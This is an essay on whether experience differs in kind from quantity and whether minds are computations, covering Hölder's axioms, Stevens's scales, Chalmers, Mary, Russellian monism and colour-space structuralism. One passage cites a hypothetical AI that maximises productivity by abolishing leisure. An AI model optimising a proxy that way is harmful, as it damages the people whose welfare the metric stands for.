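# Quantities, Qualia and the Question Whether Minds Are Computations

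## What quantity, quality, computation and optimisation mean here

Philosophers of mind disagree about how much of a mind can be expressed in numbers and formal descriptions. They dispute whether qualitative experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a burn, differs in kind from anything a measurement or formal structure could state, and whether a mind, including its feelings, is a computation. Both questions matter in practice because governments, companies and machines often try to raise some measurable figure. If the goodness of a life depends partly on how it feels, that figure may leave out something that matters.

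*The Map and the Territory* (2025), an essay by a builder of encrypted search systems, treats most of these ideas together. It argues that felt experience comes first and measurement second, that every metric of welfare is only a map of something felt, and that a machine that optimises the metric hard enough will stop promoting welfare. The argument is easy to follow but hard to check, because people use its main terms loosely.

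### Quantity

In the strict sense, a quantity is an attribute with the structure needed for positive real numbers to express the ratios between its instances. The everyday sense, anything with a number on it, is too broad because it includes footballers, whose shirt numbers don't express ratios. The strict idea goes back to Euclid, and Otto Hölder, a mathematician at Leipzig, set out the required structure as seven axioms in 1901. Michell and Ernst (1996) translated his paper into English in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*.

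His axioms concern magnitudes. A magnitude is one particular amount of an attribute, such as the length of one table. Any two magnitudes are either the same, or one is greater than the other. Any two have a sum, which is greater than either. If *a* is less than *b*, there is a magnitude that can be added to *a* to give *b*. The grouping of a sum does not matter, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*). There is no smallest magnitude, and the series of magnitudes has no gaps.

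From these Hölder proved that the order of addition does not matter either, and that enough copies of a small magnitude always exceed a large one. To measure a rod of length *a* with a unit rod of length *b*, we compare *n* copies of the rod with *m* copies of the unit, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*. The ratio of *a* to *b* is greater than *m*/*n* exactly when the *n* copies of the rod are longer. These comparisons split the fractions into those less than the ratio and the rest, and exactly one real number, *r*, lies at the boundary between them. So *a* = *r* × *b*, and *r* is the measure of the rod in those units.

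*Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) defines scientific measurement as the discovery or estimation of *r*, the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same attribute. Michell adds that additive structure is always an empirical hypothesis, so a scientist who claims to measure an attribute owes some evidence that the attribute has it. Addition need not correspond to physically joining objects. Rods laid end to end add their lengths, but pouring one jug of water at 30 degrees into another at 30 degrees does not make the water hotter, and the evidence that temperature is a quantity is indirect.

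Psychologists mostly use a looser definition of measurement. S. S. Stevens, a psychophysicist who studied how sensations depend on physical stimuli, defined it in 1946 as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. He then classified the rules by how much information the numerals carry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes. The footballers' numbers only label the players, so they form what Stevens called a nominal scale. His other three scales record more information. The street numbers in the table below are from a later list of Stevens's own examples, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

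| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers record | Conversions that lose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Street numbers | Order | Any that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Order and differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Length in metres | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number |

The last column can be used to test whether a comparison depends on the choice of scale. Ratios of Celsius temperatures do, because the zero is arbitrary. 60 is twice 30, but 60 °C and 30 °C convert to 140 °F and 86 °F. Equal differences survive the conversion, since the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 in Celsius both become steps of 18 in Fahrenheit. A 60-inch plank is twice as long as a 30-inch plank in any unit. House number 40 is further up the street than number 20, but the numbers alone are not enough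 to work out how much further.

A quantity is an attribute whose instances stand in ratios to one another, or at least have differences that can be ordered and compared. This definition is somewhat wider than Hölder's, but it excludes attributes that are only ordered.

### Quality and experience

Aristotle drew the contrast differently. He held that quantities can be equal or unequal but have no degrees, since one thing cannot be more four-foot than another. Qualities such as paleness and hotness do have degrees, but he thought they could not be called equal. This division did not last. In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme drew geometrical figures for the intensities of qualities, including velocity, and nineteenth-century physicists brought heat into mechanics. Galileo had by then located tastes and colours in the perceiver rather than in bodies, and how things feel was what people still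 treated as quality.

An experience is any state that there is something it is like to be in, to use Thomas Nagel's phrase. Having experiences is also called phenomenal consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Some experiences have valence, which is how good or bad they feel to whoever has them.

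Qualia (singular "quale") are the felt characters of experiences. Philosophers use the word in stronger and weaker senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes four. In the weakest sense, qualia are whatever makes seeing a turquoise patch different, for the person seeing it, from seeing a dull brown one, and their existence is hard to deny. C. I. Lewis, in 1929, used the word for the properties of inner, non-physical objects called sense data. In the most common recent use, which does not involve such objects, qualia are intrinsic features of an experience that alone determine what it is like, and that could vary while the experience continued to represent the same things in the world. Daniel Dennett takes the word to imply even more, namely features that are non-physical, that nobody can put into words, and that the person who has them cannot be mistaken about.

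Dennett rejects qualia of this last kind, but a reader could agree with him and still accept that burns hurt. The argument below relies only on the weakest sense of the word, which leaves open whether qualia are physical.

### Computation

A computation is a rule-governed sequence of states that one can specify without naming the material that carries it out. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, offers an example about as small as they come, a machine that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states, S1 and S2, and this is its complete description:

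| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| On receiving a 1 | Output "Odd" and go to S2 | Output "Even" and go to S1 |

The machine starts in S1. Three 1s in a row produce "Odd", "Even", "Odd", and leave it in S2.

According to Block, the table fully defines S1. S1 is the first of two states of a machine. When the machine receives a 1 in the first state, it outputs "Odd" and moves to the second. When it receives a 1 in the second state, it outputs "Even" and moves back. Gears, a circuit, or two people who each look after one box of the table could do this. The table describes a structure, which is a pattern of relations among items that leaves open what the items are in themselves. Family trees and underground maps also describe structures, and neither needs numbers.

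Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. Philosophers dispute whether this relation is a plain fact about the system. Campero and colleagues report that Hilary Putnam and John Searle took it to be observer-relative, meaning that it holds only because someone interprets the system in a certain way. Others, including David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini, reply that causes and mechanisms inside the system determine whether it implements a computation.

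Computationalism is a family of views on which minds are computations, and these views differ in how much of the mind they cover. A modest computationalist holds that thinking, including reasoning, remembering and parsing a sentence, is computation, but takes no position on why a burn hurts. A computational functionalist, in a tradition that began with Putnam in the 1960s, holds that carrying out the right computation is also enough for experience. Someone can consistently accept the modest view and reject the functionalist one.

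Functionalism is a broader view than computational functionalism, and in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) attribute a good deal of confusion to people conflating the two. A functionalist holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, much as a heart is whatever pumps blood. But the role of pain might include effects on hormones and the body's upkeep that are more than data processing. Functionalism would then be true of pain, and computational functionalism false. Computational functionalism also doesn't settle whether today's computers could feel anything. Campero and colleagues note that a computational functionalist may think the computation has to be analogue, and so deny that any digital machine has experiences.

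### Supervenience

One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. Her copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because those supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. Authorship and auction price do not supervene on that arrangement, since the copy has a different painter and will sell for much less.

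The word "can" in the definition has a stronger and a weaker sense. The surface area of a perfect sphere supervenes on its volume in the stronger sense, because the relation holds in every possible world. The electrical conductivity of a metal supervenes on its thermal conductivity only in the weaker sense, because the relation depends on the Wiedemann–Franz law, and most philosophers would accept that the laws of nature could have been different. Almost everyone, including Cartesian dualists, accepts that the mind supervenes on the physical in the weaker sense. Physicalists need it to supervene in the stronger sense, as Chandaria and colleagues explain. Property dualists, who take experience to be a further feature of the world that laws tie to physical states, accept only the weaker.

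Computational functionalism is a supervenience claim. Its adherents hold that if two systems run the same computation, of the kind relevant to experience, they cannot differ in what they feel, however else they differ.

### Optimisation

An optimiser is any process that selects the options ranking highest by some criterion. The criterion is usually an objective function, which gives each option a number, and options with higher numbers rank higher.

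For example, a route planner's objective might be the number of minutes saved relative to a slow baseline. If three routes take 38, 41 and 52 minutes, and the 41-minute route runs along the sea, the planner returns the 38-minute route. It would do so however fine the view, because the objective does not include the view. For the same reason, two 38-minute routes score the same even if one is lovely and the other grim.

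When people cannot measure what they care about, they often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *The Map and the Territory* lists happiness surveys as a proxy for happiness, gross domestic product for prosperity and life expectancy for the quality of life. It also describes a hypothetical AI system that maximises productivity by abolishing leisure and introducing 23-hour working days, which makes life hell.

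### The argument in six steps

The argument that joins these topics runs as follows.

1. Experience differs in kind from quantity.
2. Formal relations wholly fix what a computation is.
3. So no computation is an experience, and none guarantees one.
4. Value depends at least partly on experience.
5. An optimiser pursues only what a numerical objective represents.
6. So optimisation cannot capture value.

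Two premises are missing from the list. One is that formal relations count as quantitative, which is needed to reach step 3 because step 1 contrasts experience with quantity while step 2 is about formal relations. Block's machine shows that this assumption is substantive. Its outputs are words, and its states, S1 and S2, cannot be ranked by size, added together or expressed as a ratio. An engineer could rename the states 1 and 2, but those numerals would only be labels, like the numbers on footballers' shirts. Step 3 therefore requires either a defence of the assumption or a stronger first step, that experience differs in kind from all formal structure, whether numerical or not.

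The other missing premise, between steps 5 and 6, is that a number can track an experience only if the two are identical. The height of a mercury column is not a temperature, but it rises and falls with temperature, so people can use it to read the temperature. A difference in kind between a number and a feeling would not by itself stop the number from varying reliably with the feeling, and an objective function needs only that reliable variation to represent the feeling. Step 6 does not depend on step 3, since a person could believe that the right program would feel pain and still doubt that any objective function captures how bad the pain is.

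Every step has opponents. Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, rejected step 1. According to Michell, he believed that both the mental and the physical are fundamentally quantitative. Anyone who thinks that a computation works on representations with content, meaning that they are about something, must reject step 2. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational functionalism, defines that view in these terms.

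Computational functionalists deny step 3 entirely. Chalmers, though a dualist, denies half of it, because he thinks that experience would accompany the right computation by a law of nature. Other philosophers accept step 3 without relying on step 1. Searle tied consciousness to the biological causal powers of the brain, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) recounts. Proponents of integrated information theory tie it to a physical substrate's power to affect itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) presents this challenge alongside Searle's.

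Strict desire theorists deny step 4, because they think a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied, whether or not the person feels the difference. Anyone who allows an optimiser to work from a bare ranking of options will reject step 5, though representation theorems (proofs about when numbers can stand in for a ranking) complicate that reply. Opponents of step 6 think a detailed enough model could predict how people will fare without any grasp of what their lives feel like. *The Map and the Territory* mentions this possibility, calls it the optimistic case, and leans towards keeping humans in the loop.

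## The case that experience differs in kind from quantity

Step 1 is older than experimental psychology. Galileo reached a version of it in *The Assayer* (1623) while asking what heat is. He could not think of a body without giving it some shape, size and place, and taking it to be moving or still, touching other bodies or not, and one or many, but he could easily think of it without making it red, bitter or noisy. He concluded that colours, tastes and smells are mere names as far as the objects are concerned, and that they would vanish if there were no living creatures.

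Galileo's best example is a feather. It tickles almost unbearably when drawn across the upper lip, but we hardly feel it on other parts of the body. The feather only moves and touches in both places, so nobody should credit it with a further power of tickling. Galileo thought heat was similar. In his view, fire is a mass of tiny particles with certain shapes and speeds, and warmth is what we feel when they enter us.

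Philip Goff, a philosopher who thinks that experience exists throughout nature, argues in Scientific American's *Galileo's Big Mistake* that Galileo had to take qualities out of the physical world before he could make mathematics the language of science, because a purely quantitative vocabulary cannot express qualities. If so, scientists have succeeded with a method that left experience out from the start, and their success is no reason to expect the method to explain experience.

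Galileo's text supports only part of this. The original Italian places the qualities in the "sensitive body", which is still a body, although the usual English translation has "consciousness". He also wrote that heat is pleasant or unpleasant depending on the speed of the particles, so he accepted that a feeling can vary with a quantity.

Leibniz denied that the shapes and motions of a perceiver's parts could explain its perceptions. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), he imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

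A visitor who looked only at the cogs of a real mill might not notice that it grinds flour, but could work this out by following what each part does to the next. Modern defenders of Leibniz think that nobody could work out a feeling in this way, so they reject the objection that his visitor misses it only by standing too close. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, makes the same distinction. The "easy problems" are to explain how a system tells stimuli apart, reports its own states or controls its behaviour, and a description of the right mechanism solves them. The "hard problem" is to explain why any of this comes with experience.

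Henri Bergson denied in *Time and Free Will* (1889) that a feeling could have a size, which neither Galileo nor Leibniz had done. The longer of two lengths contains the shorter with something left over. Bergson could find nothing like this in sensations, since a severe pain does not consist of a mild pain plus some more pain.

Bergson asked his readers to prick one hand with a pin, more and more deeply. They would feel a tickle, then a touch, then a prick, then a pain at one point, and finally a pain spreading around it. He considered these different sensations, which we put in order because we know that the pressure is increasing. He treated brightness in the same way. If four candles light a sheet of paper and someone puts them out one by one, he thought that we see a series of different shades, although we describe them as the same white getting dimmer. In both cases, he believed, we mistake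 a change in the amount of the cause for a change in the amount of the sensation.

In effect, Bergson denied that sensations add up as Hölder's magnitudes do. He may be right if adding means joining one sensation to another, but it does not follow that sensations have no quantity. Temperature is a quantity, even though we cannot add temperatures by pouring water together. The pinprick suits Bergson's argument because the sensation changes its character and spreads as it gets stronger. A tone that grows louder at a steady pitch is a harder case for him. Psychophysicists have tried to settle the matter by experiment, with disputed results.

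### Three different claims

The literature often conflates Bergson's claim about number with the modern argument about structure and a third claim about objectivity.

An attribute that is not numerical may still be wholly structural, as kinship is. An attribute is non-structural if a description of relations alone cannot capture it. If mass has an inner nature, that nature might be non-structural, and it need not be subjective.

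An attribute is subjective if a person can fully grasp it only from a particular point of view. Nagel argued in 1974 that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat because we cannot take up a bat's point of view. His claim is about how we come to know an experience, and it leaves open what the experience is. Even if only I can know an experience from the inside, it could still be a state of my brain. A subjective experience can also have numerical features, since one headache can last twice as long as another.

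The six-step argument needs the claim about structure, since a computation such as Block's odd-or-even machine need not involve any magnitudes.

*Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* points out that philosophers use "structural" more or less interchangeably with "relational", "dispositional" and "extrinsic", although these terms are not equivalent. A ball, for example, is round regardless of what else exists, yet geometry describes its roundness completely.

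*Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics* (Alter and Pereboom, 2021) gives two definitions of a structural property. On the first, from Chalmers, a property is structural if we can fully describe it using logical and mathematical terms and the concepts of space, time and laws of nature. On the second, which Pereboom developed from Leibniz, a property is structural if it is a relation to other things, or if an object has it entirely because of how its parts are related. A ball is round because of the distances between its parts, so its roundness is structural on both definitions.

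### The structure-and-dynamics argument

Chalmers's argument has become known as the structure and dynamics argument, and Torin Alter published a careful defence of it in 2016. *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited* (Mărăşoiu, 2020) discusses Alter's version. "Structural" here includes dynamics, meaning how a structure changes over time. Alter's version runs roughly as follows.

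1. All physical truths are purely structural.
2. Purely structural truths entail, by reasoning alone, only more purely structural truths.
3. Some truths about consciousness are not purely structural.
4. So no one could deduce all the truths about consciousness from the complete physical truth.

The way physicists specify things supports premise 1. They specify a particle's mass by how forces accelerate it, and its charge by how it attracts and repels other particles. Chalmers does not think future physics will differ in this respect. Relativity and quantum mechanics added only new structures and new laws for how those structures change.

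Alyssa Ney, a philosopher of physics, objects that physicists also say what kind of property mass is. They represent it by a single positive number, and charge by a different sort of mathematical object. Alter and Pereboom answer that such a description is still structural on Chalmers's definition, even if it is not relational. Mărăşoiu attacks the premise by appealing to everyday objects. He thinks that truths about them are physical truths too, and that some are not purely structural.

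Alter and Pereboom avoid both objections by starting the argument from whichever physical truths are purely structural, without taking a position on whether there are others. This weaker argument no longer counts against every kind of physicalism, but it still counts against the view that experience is nothing over and above structure. That is the view that matters for the question of whether a mind is a computation.

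Chalmers supports premise 2 with examples from other sciences. Chemistry follows from physics and biology from chemistry, sometimes very surprisingly, but the result is always a more complicated pattern of arrangement and change. Growth, metabolism and reproduction are things organisms do, and once biologists have explained how the parts of an organism do them, nothing about life is left to explain.

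Daniel Dennett uses the example of vitalism against Chalmers. Vitalists thought that life needed a special ingredient, and Dennett suggests that one of them could have announced a "hard problem" of life that would look foolish today. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether any mechanism could perform the functions of life, but hardly any of them thought that life involved anything beyond those functions, as he thinks consciousness does. His reply seems historically fair, though it does not show that the intuition about consciousness will last any longer than vitalism did.

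The argument also faces a technical problem, because Chalmers elsewhere defines spatial terms by their role in causing experiences of space. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers argue that a truth about space is then already partly about experience, so some truths about experience follow trivially from structural ones. Roelofs argues in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small, well-motivated change to the premise avoids the problem.

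### Mary

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, and the best-known support for that premise is a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. When she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does learn this, then the physical facts she knew were not all the facts.

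C. D. Broad had made a similar point in 1925 with a "mathematical archangel" who could not deduce what ammonia smells like from its atoms. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist who worked on the physiology of colour vision, was a little like Mary because his own retinas had no cones. Unlike Mary, who knows all the science, he knew only the science of his day.

The story supports a claim about structure as well as neurons, because Mary can also learn from her books how colours compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on qualia includes relations of similarity and difference in what she knows before her release, so she can know that orange is more like red than like green. If she learns anything new from the rose, then, it is not just another such relation. Some philosophers reply that the full pattern of similarities would settle how each colour looks. Chalmers accepts that experiences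 form a pattern, but he thinks the similarities hold between particular felt qualities, and that we can conceive of the same formal pattern without any feeling.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow say that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising red things by sight, imagining red and remembering it, but learns no fact. The entry on qualia has a good objection. If the rose is a specific shade, red-17, Mary knows what it is like to see that shade while she looks at it. But human memory for colour is coarse, so shortly afterwards she could not tell red-17 from red-18, or imagine one and not the other. She had the knowledge without the abilities, so they cannot be the same thing.

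Other physicalists deny that she learns anything. Illusionists, for example, think that experience in this sense only seems to exist. Jackson himself later became a physicalist and gave up the argument.

### One property under two concepts

The argument concludes that we cannot deduce facts about experience from facts about quantities. The most serious objection is that it does not follow that experience and quantity are different things in the world. People knew about heat long before they knew about molecules, and they could not have discovered by reflecting on their idea of heat that the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. Yet the two concepts refer to one property. Brian Loar and David Papineau think that an experience and a brain state are likewise one thing, described by two concepts.

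Loar's account starts from the concepts we use to recognise things. A walker may keep noticing a certain kind of cactus and think of it as "one of those", without any theory of what it is. Loar held that we think of our own experiences in this way, except that we do not pick them out by some further appearance. Papineau suggested that when we think about an experience in this way, we use the experience itself or an imagined copy of it. A person who has never had the experience therefore cannot have the concept.

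This predicts what happens to Mary. When she walks out and sees the rose, she acquires a new concept and with it a new thought, but the thought is about a property she already knew under its scientific name. Similarly, someone who knows that Cicero was an orator can be surprised to hear that Tully was, although Cicero and Tully are the same man. The objection is powerful because it is consistent with everything plausible in the story and also explains why we would be tempted to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

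Chalmers replies that heat and water are bad models. From a complete physical description of the world, Mary could work out that water is H₂O, because she could work out which stuff fills the lakes and falls as rain. She could not work out from the same description that a certain brain state is a certain experience, so physicalists have to accept that identity as a basic principle that follows from nothing else. Elsewhere in science, Chalmers says, the only such principles are fundamental laws, which connect distinct properties. He thinks physicalists have found something that looks like a law and called it an identity to save their theory.

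He also relies on an idea of Saul Kripke's. We seem able to conceive of heat turning out not to be molecular motion. Kripke says we are imagining a world where something else gives people sensations of heat. That world is possible, and our only mistake is calling the other thing "heat". The same explanation doesn't work when we conceive of pain and brain activity occurring separately, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

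Chalmers turned this into a formal argument. Let *P* be the complete physical truth about the world and *Q* some truth about experience, such as the fact that someone is in pain.

1. "*P* and not *Q*" is conceivable, meaning that reasoning alone cannot rule it out.
2. If so, there is a possible world such that, if it turned out to be the actual one, "*P* and not *Q*" would be true.
3. In that case, either a true physical duplicate of our world could lack *Q*, or experience depends on something that underlies physical structure.
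4. If a true physical duplicate could lack *Q*, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false, or experience depends on something that underlies physical structure.

The complication in step 3 is that a world might match ours in all its structure but differ in whatever has that structure, in which case it would not be a true duplicate.

Loar and Papineau must reject step 2. Chalmers grants that they can do so by saying that experience is a special case because our concepts of it are special. He has a separate reply to Loar. The walker's and the botanist's concepts can pick out the same cactus because the walker picks it out by how it looks, and the botanist can find out what looks like that. Loar says that our concepts of experience do not depend on an appearance in this way. Chalmers thinks this removes Loar's reason for expecting those concepts to pick out the same things as scientific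 concepts.

Physicalists have answers. Papineau holds that identities never need explaining, and indeed nobody asks why Cicero is Tully. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker doubt that we could deduce even the facts about water from physics, which would make experience less of an exception. Chalmers disputes both claims. Choosing between the two sides means deciding whether it is less odd to accept identities unlike any others, as Loar and Papineau do, or fundamental laws about experience in addition to the laws of physics, as Chalmers does.

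The gap in deduction seems to me much better supported than the gap in things. Step 1 of the six-step argument is fairly secure as a claim about descriptions but open as a claim about the world, and Step 3 depends on the claim about the world. A person could study a program forever without learning what it is like to be the machine that runs it, and running the program might still be the experience.

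### Newman's objection

The idea that physicists know only structure comes from Bertrand Russell, who defended it in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). A year later the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if physicists know only purely abstract structure, they know almost nothing about the world.

Suppose someone says that a box contains three things and that some unspecified relation puts them in order. The box contains a spoon, a shoe and a lemon. In mathematics a list of pairs counts as a relation, and the list (spoon, shoe), (shoe, lemon), (spoon, lemon) puts the three things in order. A list like this can be written for any three things.

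The same construction works for every structure. Suppose the members of a set *S* stand in a relation *R*, and let *A* be any set with the same number of members. We can match the members one to one, writing *f*(*x*) for the member of *A* matched with *x*, and define a relation on *A* that holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) exactly when *R* holds between *x* and *y*. *A* then has the same structure as *S*. So if we say that the world has a certain structure, without saying which relations make it up, we say only that it contains enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

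The natural remedy is to name the relations, for example by saying that one event causes another. Chalmers's definition of structure allows this because it includes laws, space and time, so physics as he describes it is not empty. But we must then understand causation or space as more than pure structure. People who think that experience is more than structure sometimes welcome this, since it suggests that the world must contain more than structure anyway. This gives them only limited support, because the extra ingredient could be causation, with no experience in it.

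### What might fill the gap

Dualists take experience to be as basic as mass and charge. They think laws connect it to physical states, so a dualist who knew all these laws could work out from a brain scan how much pain someone was in, even though the pain would not be physical.

Dualists disagree about whether experiences have physical effects. Interactionists say they do, and Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics may leave room for this. In its standard formulation, a measurement makes a system jump from a combination of possible states into a definite one. Physicists do not agree on what counts as a measurement, so an interactionist can say that conscious observation does. Epiphenomenalists say that experiences have no physical effects. On their view, pain does not make anyone pull a hand from a flame or say "that hurts". Chalmers notes that no observation directly contradicts this, since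 we only see that one thing regularly follows another, but most people find it very hard to believe.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, Russellian monists hold that physicists tell us what mass and charge do but not what they are, and that what they are is experience or its ingredients. The view is attractive because it gives physical structure something to be the structure of, and lets experience play a part in physical causation without interfering from outside the physical world. Some philosophers, including James Ladyman and Don Ross, reject it because they think there may be nothing beneath the structure.

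Panpsychists such as Goff hold that the underlying properties are themselves experiences, though these need not resemble ours. In the version Goff defended in 2017, they belong to the cosmos as a whole rather than to particles. Panpsychists who start from particles face the combination problem, which is the difficulty of explaining how many tiny experiences could add up to a person's single experience. Goff instead has to explain how one cosmic subject could give rise to many separate ones.

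Other Russellian monists say that the underlying properties are not experiences, but make up experiences when arranged in the right way. Montero (2010), in *A Russellian Response to the Structural Argument Against Physicalism*, defends a physicalist view of this type. She accepts the premises of the structural argument and denies that consciousness is fundamental. If her position is coherent, someone can think experience is more than structure without thinking it is more than physical.

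Idealists hold that everything is mental. The encyclopedia describes Leibniz as an idealist Russellian monist, since his basic substances are like minds. Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher and trained computer engineer, defends a modern version in which individual creatures are parts of a single universal consciousness that have become cut off from the rest, much as a patient with dissociative identity disorder seems to have several separate personalities. He thinks matter is how the mental activity outside a creature appears to it.

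Kastrup holds that quantities are descriptions of experience. A suitcase's weight in kilograms, for example, is a useful summary of how hard it feels to lift and how the needle on a scale looks, among other things. He therefore thinks physicalists have the problem backwards when they try to derive experience from quantities. His view avoids the need to explain how matter produces minds, but he must explain how one mind divides into many. He compares this division to a psychiatric disorder, but the analogy does not yet provide a mechanism.

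## The case that qualities are positions in a structure

The structure-and-dynamics argument requires some truth about consciousness that is not purely structural, and the usual example is how red looks. Structuralists about experience think the example fails. They hold that an experience of red has its character because of how much it resembles experiences of orange, pink, green and every other colour the subject can see. If they are right, a full description of these resemblances would completely describe how red looks.

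It is uncontroversial that some other things are positions in a structure. Tuesday is the day between Monday and Wednesday, and nobody looks for an inner nature that makes it Tuesday. Red seems different, because when we look at a tomato we seem to see a quality, not a place in a list. Structuralists answer by pointing to how detailed the resemblances among colours are.

### Mapping colours by similarity

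Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, defines a quality space as an ordering of the qualities a sense presents, in which colours (or tastes, or pitches) lie closer together the more alike they are. He takes from Wilfrid Sellars a distinction between the colour of an apple and the property of a person's sensation that makes the apple look that colour. When the apple looks red, the sensation has a property Sellars called red\*, but is not itself red. Sellars introduced red\* by an analogy with red that covers only resemblances. Red\* is more like orange\* than like green\*, as red is more like orange than like green. So the first thing we learn about the quality of a sensation is its place among other such qualities.

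To see how a map comes out of people's judgments, suppose a woman rates how different three colours look, with 0 for no difference. She gives red and orange a 3, red and purple a 4, and orange and purple a 5. We put red at the point (0, 0) and orange three units away at (3, 0). Purple, at some point (*x*, *y*), has to be 4 units from red and 5 from orange:

*x*² + *y*² = 16

(*x* − 3)² + *y*² = 25

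Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 9 − 6*x* = 9, so *x* = 0 and *y* is 4 or −4. Purple goes at (0, 4) or at its mirror image (0, −4), and both positions fit the ratings equally well. Rotating the map or sliding it across the page makes no difference either, because only the distances represent anything.

Real ratings rarely fit this neatly. If she had given orange and purple an 8, no map would have fitted exactly, since the straight line between them cannot be longer than the route through red, which has a length of 7. Multidimensional scaling finds the map that fits best. In its simplest form, a computer shifts the points until the sum of (rating − distance)² over all pairs is as small as possible, and the experimenter adds dimensions if the fit is still poor. For example, four colours that all looked equally different would not fit on a flat page, but they would fit in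 three dimensions, at the corners of a triangular pyramid.

The shape of the finished map can differ from the arrangement of the physical stimuli. Wavelengths run along a line from short to long, but *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) points out that the colours form a ring, because the violet at one end of the spectrum looks rather like the red at the other. The full space also has dimensions for saturation and lightness.

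People can judge how similar colours look without using numbers. An experimenter can show them a reference chip and two others, and ask which of the two looks more like the reference. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) treats this relation, relative similarity, as a kind of order. If people's answers are consistent enough, we can order and compare the differences between colours, as a quantity requires, although red itself is not an amount of anything.

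A single point may be too exact to represent an experience. An object at the edge of our vision can look merely red, but crimson when we look straight at it. *Modeling Mental Qualities* therefore represents qualities as regions of the space.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, objects to building the space from ratings because they rely on introspection, and nobody can independently check whether a person has the same quality on two occasions. He uses just noticeable differences instead. Two stimuli are just noticeably different if a person can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. The experimenter starts with one colour, finds its nearest distinguishable neighbours in every direction, then finds theirs, and continues until a further change would make the stimulus imperceptible. Rosenthal argues that a person who tells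 two stimuli apart must perceive them through different mental qualities, so a map of the stimuli also maps the qualities.

Experiments with forced guesses show that people can sometimes tell stimuli apart without being aware of them, and Rosenthal concludes that mental qualities can occur unconsciously. A position in his space therefore cannot by itself make a quality felt. He accepts that he needs a further step to get from a quality's role in perception to its conscious appearance, and he argues that this step can be objective too.

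### From a map to an identity

Critics of structuralism can accept all of these maps, and even that every colour has its own position. On their view, the position identifies the colour the way a street address identifies a house, without describing what the house is made of. Structuralists go further and say that the quality consists in the position.

Holger Lyre and others defend a version that they call neurophenomenal structuralism. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* gives it two tenets. The first is that an experience's similarities to and differences from other experiences determine which experience it is. The second is that a systematic mapping connects the structure of experience to some structure in the brain. The second tenet gives neuroscientists a definite target: brain activity in which the responses to different colours resemble and differ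 from one another as the colours do. Neuroscientists have usually compared conscious with unconscious perception instead. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* criticises that approach because different groups chose different contrasts and arrived at divergent theories.

Brain imaging offers some support for this view. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* describes a study in which researchers aligned people's brain activity using only their responses to black-and-white patterns. They then showed the participants red, green and yellow rings and tried to identify the colours from the brain data. Their success suggests that different brains respond to colours in similar ways, but three colours are far too few to reveal the shape of colour space.

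Newman's objection that a bare structure fixes little more than the number of things in it also applies here. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) raises it against purely relational views. Structuralists can escape the objection by specifying that the relation is similarity in how things look. But that is a similarity between felt qualities, so their description already assumes that colours look some way to someone.

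Structuralists must also respond to the case of Mary, who knows every similarity between colours before she leaves her room. Rosenthal thinks we can describe a quality to someone who has never experienced it by comparing it with others. This is plausible for someone who has seen every shade of blue but one. David Hume thought such a person could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. But Mary has seen only black, white and grey, and it is hard to believe that a table of distances between colours would let her imagine red. A structuralist can reply that she would know what red is like without being able to imagine it, though few people will find that natural.

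If each quality is defined by its relations to all the others, Keith Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, then two people who saw red differently would see every other colour differently too. No two people can tell apart exactly the same colours, and one person's ability varies from day to day. Taken strictly, structuralism therefore implies that two people never have quite the same experience of blue. Structuralists can reply that nearly the same position gives nearly the same quality, but to support this they need a way to compare positions in two people's spaces.

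### Matching colours without names

Most earlier comparisons assumed that a red patch occupies the same place on everyone's map, then measured how well the maps agreed. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?* and matched the maps using only the distances between colours within each map.

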